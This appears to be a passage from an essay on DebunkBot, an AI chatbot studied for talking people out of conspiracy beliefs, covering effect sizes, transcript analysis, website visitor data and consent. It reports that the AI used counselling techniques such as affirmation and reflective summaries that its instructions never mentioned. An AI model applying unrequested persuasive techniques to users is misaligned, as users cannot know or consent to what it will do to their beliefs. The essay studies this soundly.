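| Original | 10.9 points |
| People knew the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 points |
| Presented as a debate | 11.9 points |
| AI told to inform, not to persuade | 11.6 points |
| AI told to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Telling people the aim made no detectable difference, unlike in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment. Only 132 people received this warning, so the study could have missed some reduction in the effect, but Costello and colleagues estimated a probability of 97% or more that at least half the effect remained. DebunkBot could therefore have asked people to consent to persuasion with little loss of effect, at least among those who agreed.

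Taking away the evidence reduced the effect by about two thirds. Without it, the model told more stories and appealed more to empathy. This is encouraging for people who would invite argument but refuse pressure, since the method they prefer also worked better. But we can't tell from the experiment how often DebunkBot would talk someone out of a true belief. Some conspiracies are real, and someone who is right about one would want to know how likely that is before starting.

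An average fall in belief can also hide people who hated the conversation. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM‐Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their own reading of the 2024 study's transcripts that resistance was central among the people most invested in their theories. Some thought the AI was naive to believe official sources. One told it, "I can't argue with a computer," and another called it "a pile of wires and electrical impulses" and told it to take a hike.

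Wardle and colleagues worry that such conversations may have strengthened some people's beliefs, and that people who decide all chatbots are "programmed by liberals" may distrust them afterwards. The transcripts can't show how common either effect was, or whether the angry participants would have refused beforehand, because people also lose their tempers in arguments they started. They do show that, besides presenting facts, the AI often asked open questions, affirmed what people said and summarised it back to them, as counsellors do in motivational interviewing, although its instructions mentioned none of these techniques. Unless a company has read what its model writes, it can't tell a user who agrees to hear counterarguments everything else the model will do.

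People who go to DebunkBot's public website come closer to asking to be talked out of a belief. The site invites them to test their beliefs against an AI and see whether they change their minds. *Debunkbot Analysis* (Dollman, 2025) examined the results from visitors who finished the conversation and let researchers use their data. Of these, 61% became less sure of their theory, 23% did not change and 17% became surer.

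These visitors differed greatly from the public. More of them had a doctorate than had stopped at high school, and 68% were Democrats or leaned that way. Many seem to have come out of curiosity. Among those who wrote at least a short description, 44% hadn't described a conspiracy theory, according to the model used to check. About 6% rated their confidence in their theory at zero both before and after, so they had no belief to be talked out of. Dollman also thinks the invitation sounds a little like a contest that visitors win by not changing their minds, which would appeal more to people who want a good argument than to people who want to be wrong less often.

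The website had no control group, so we can't tell how many visitors would have moved the slider anyway. The controlled experiments included only people who hadn't asked to be talked out of a belief. Researchers could measure the effect on people who do ask by asking visitors why they came and which methods they would accept, then randomly giving some of them an unrelated conversation first. They could also compare visitors who said they wanted the truth with those who wanted a fight.

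Roland Imhoff, a psychologist at the University of Mainz, suggested in an article by the broadcaster DW that committed believers may seldom seek out the bot. Costello has suggested to Carnegie Mellon University that people use the bot on themselves to find blind spots, which is the clearest case of someone asking to be talked out of a belief. In an interview carried by To Vima, Rand advised people who know a believer to take out a phone, open the site and try to get the believer to talk to the bot. The request then comes from someone other than the believer. For example, a nephew might hand his phone to an uncle who doubts the moon landing. The uncle may accept it out of politeness, and the AI cannot detect that he never wanted to change his mind.
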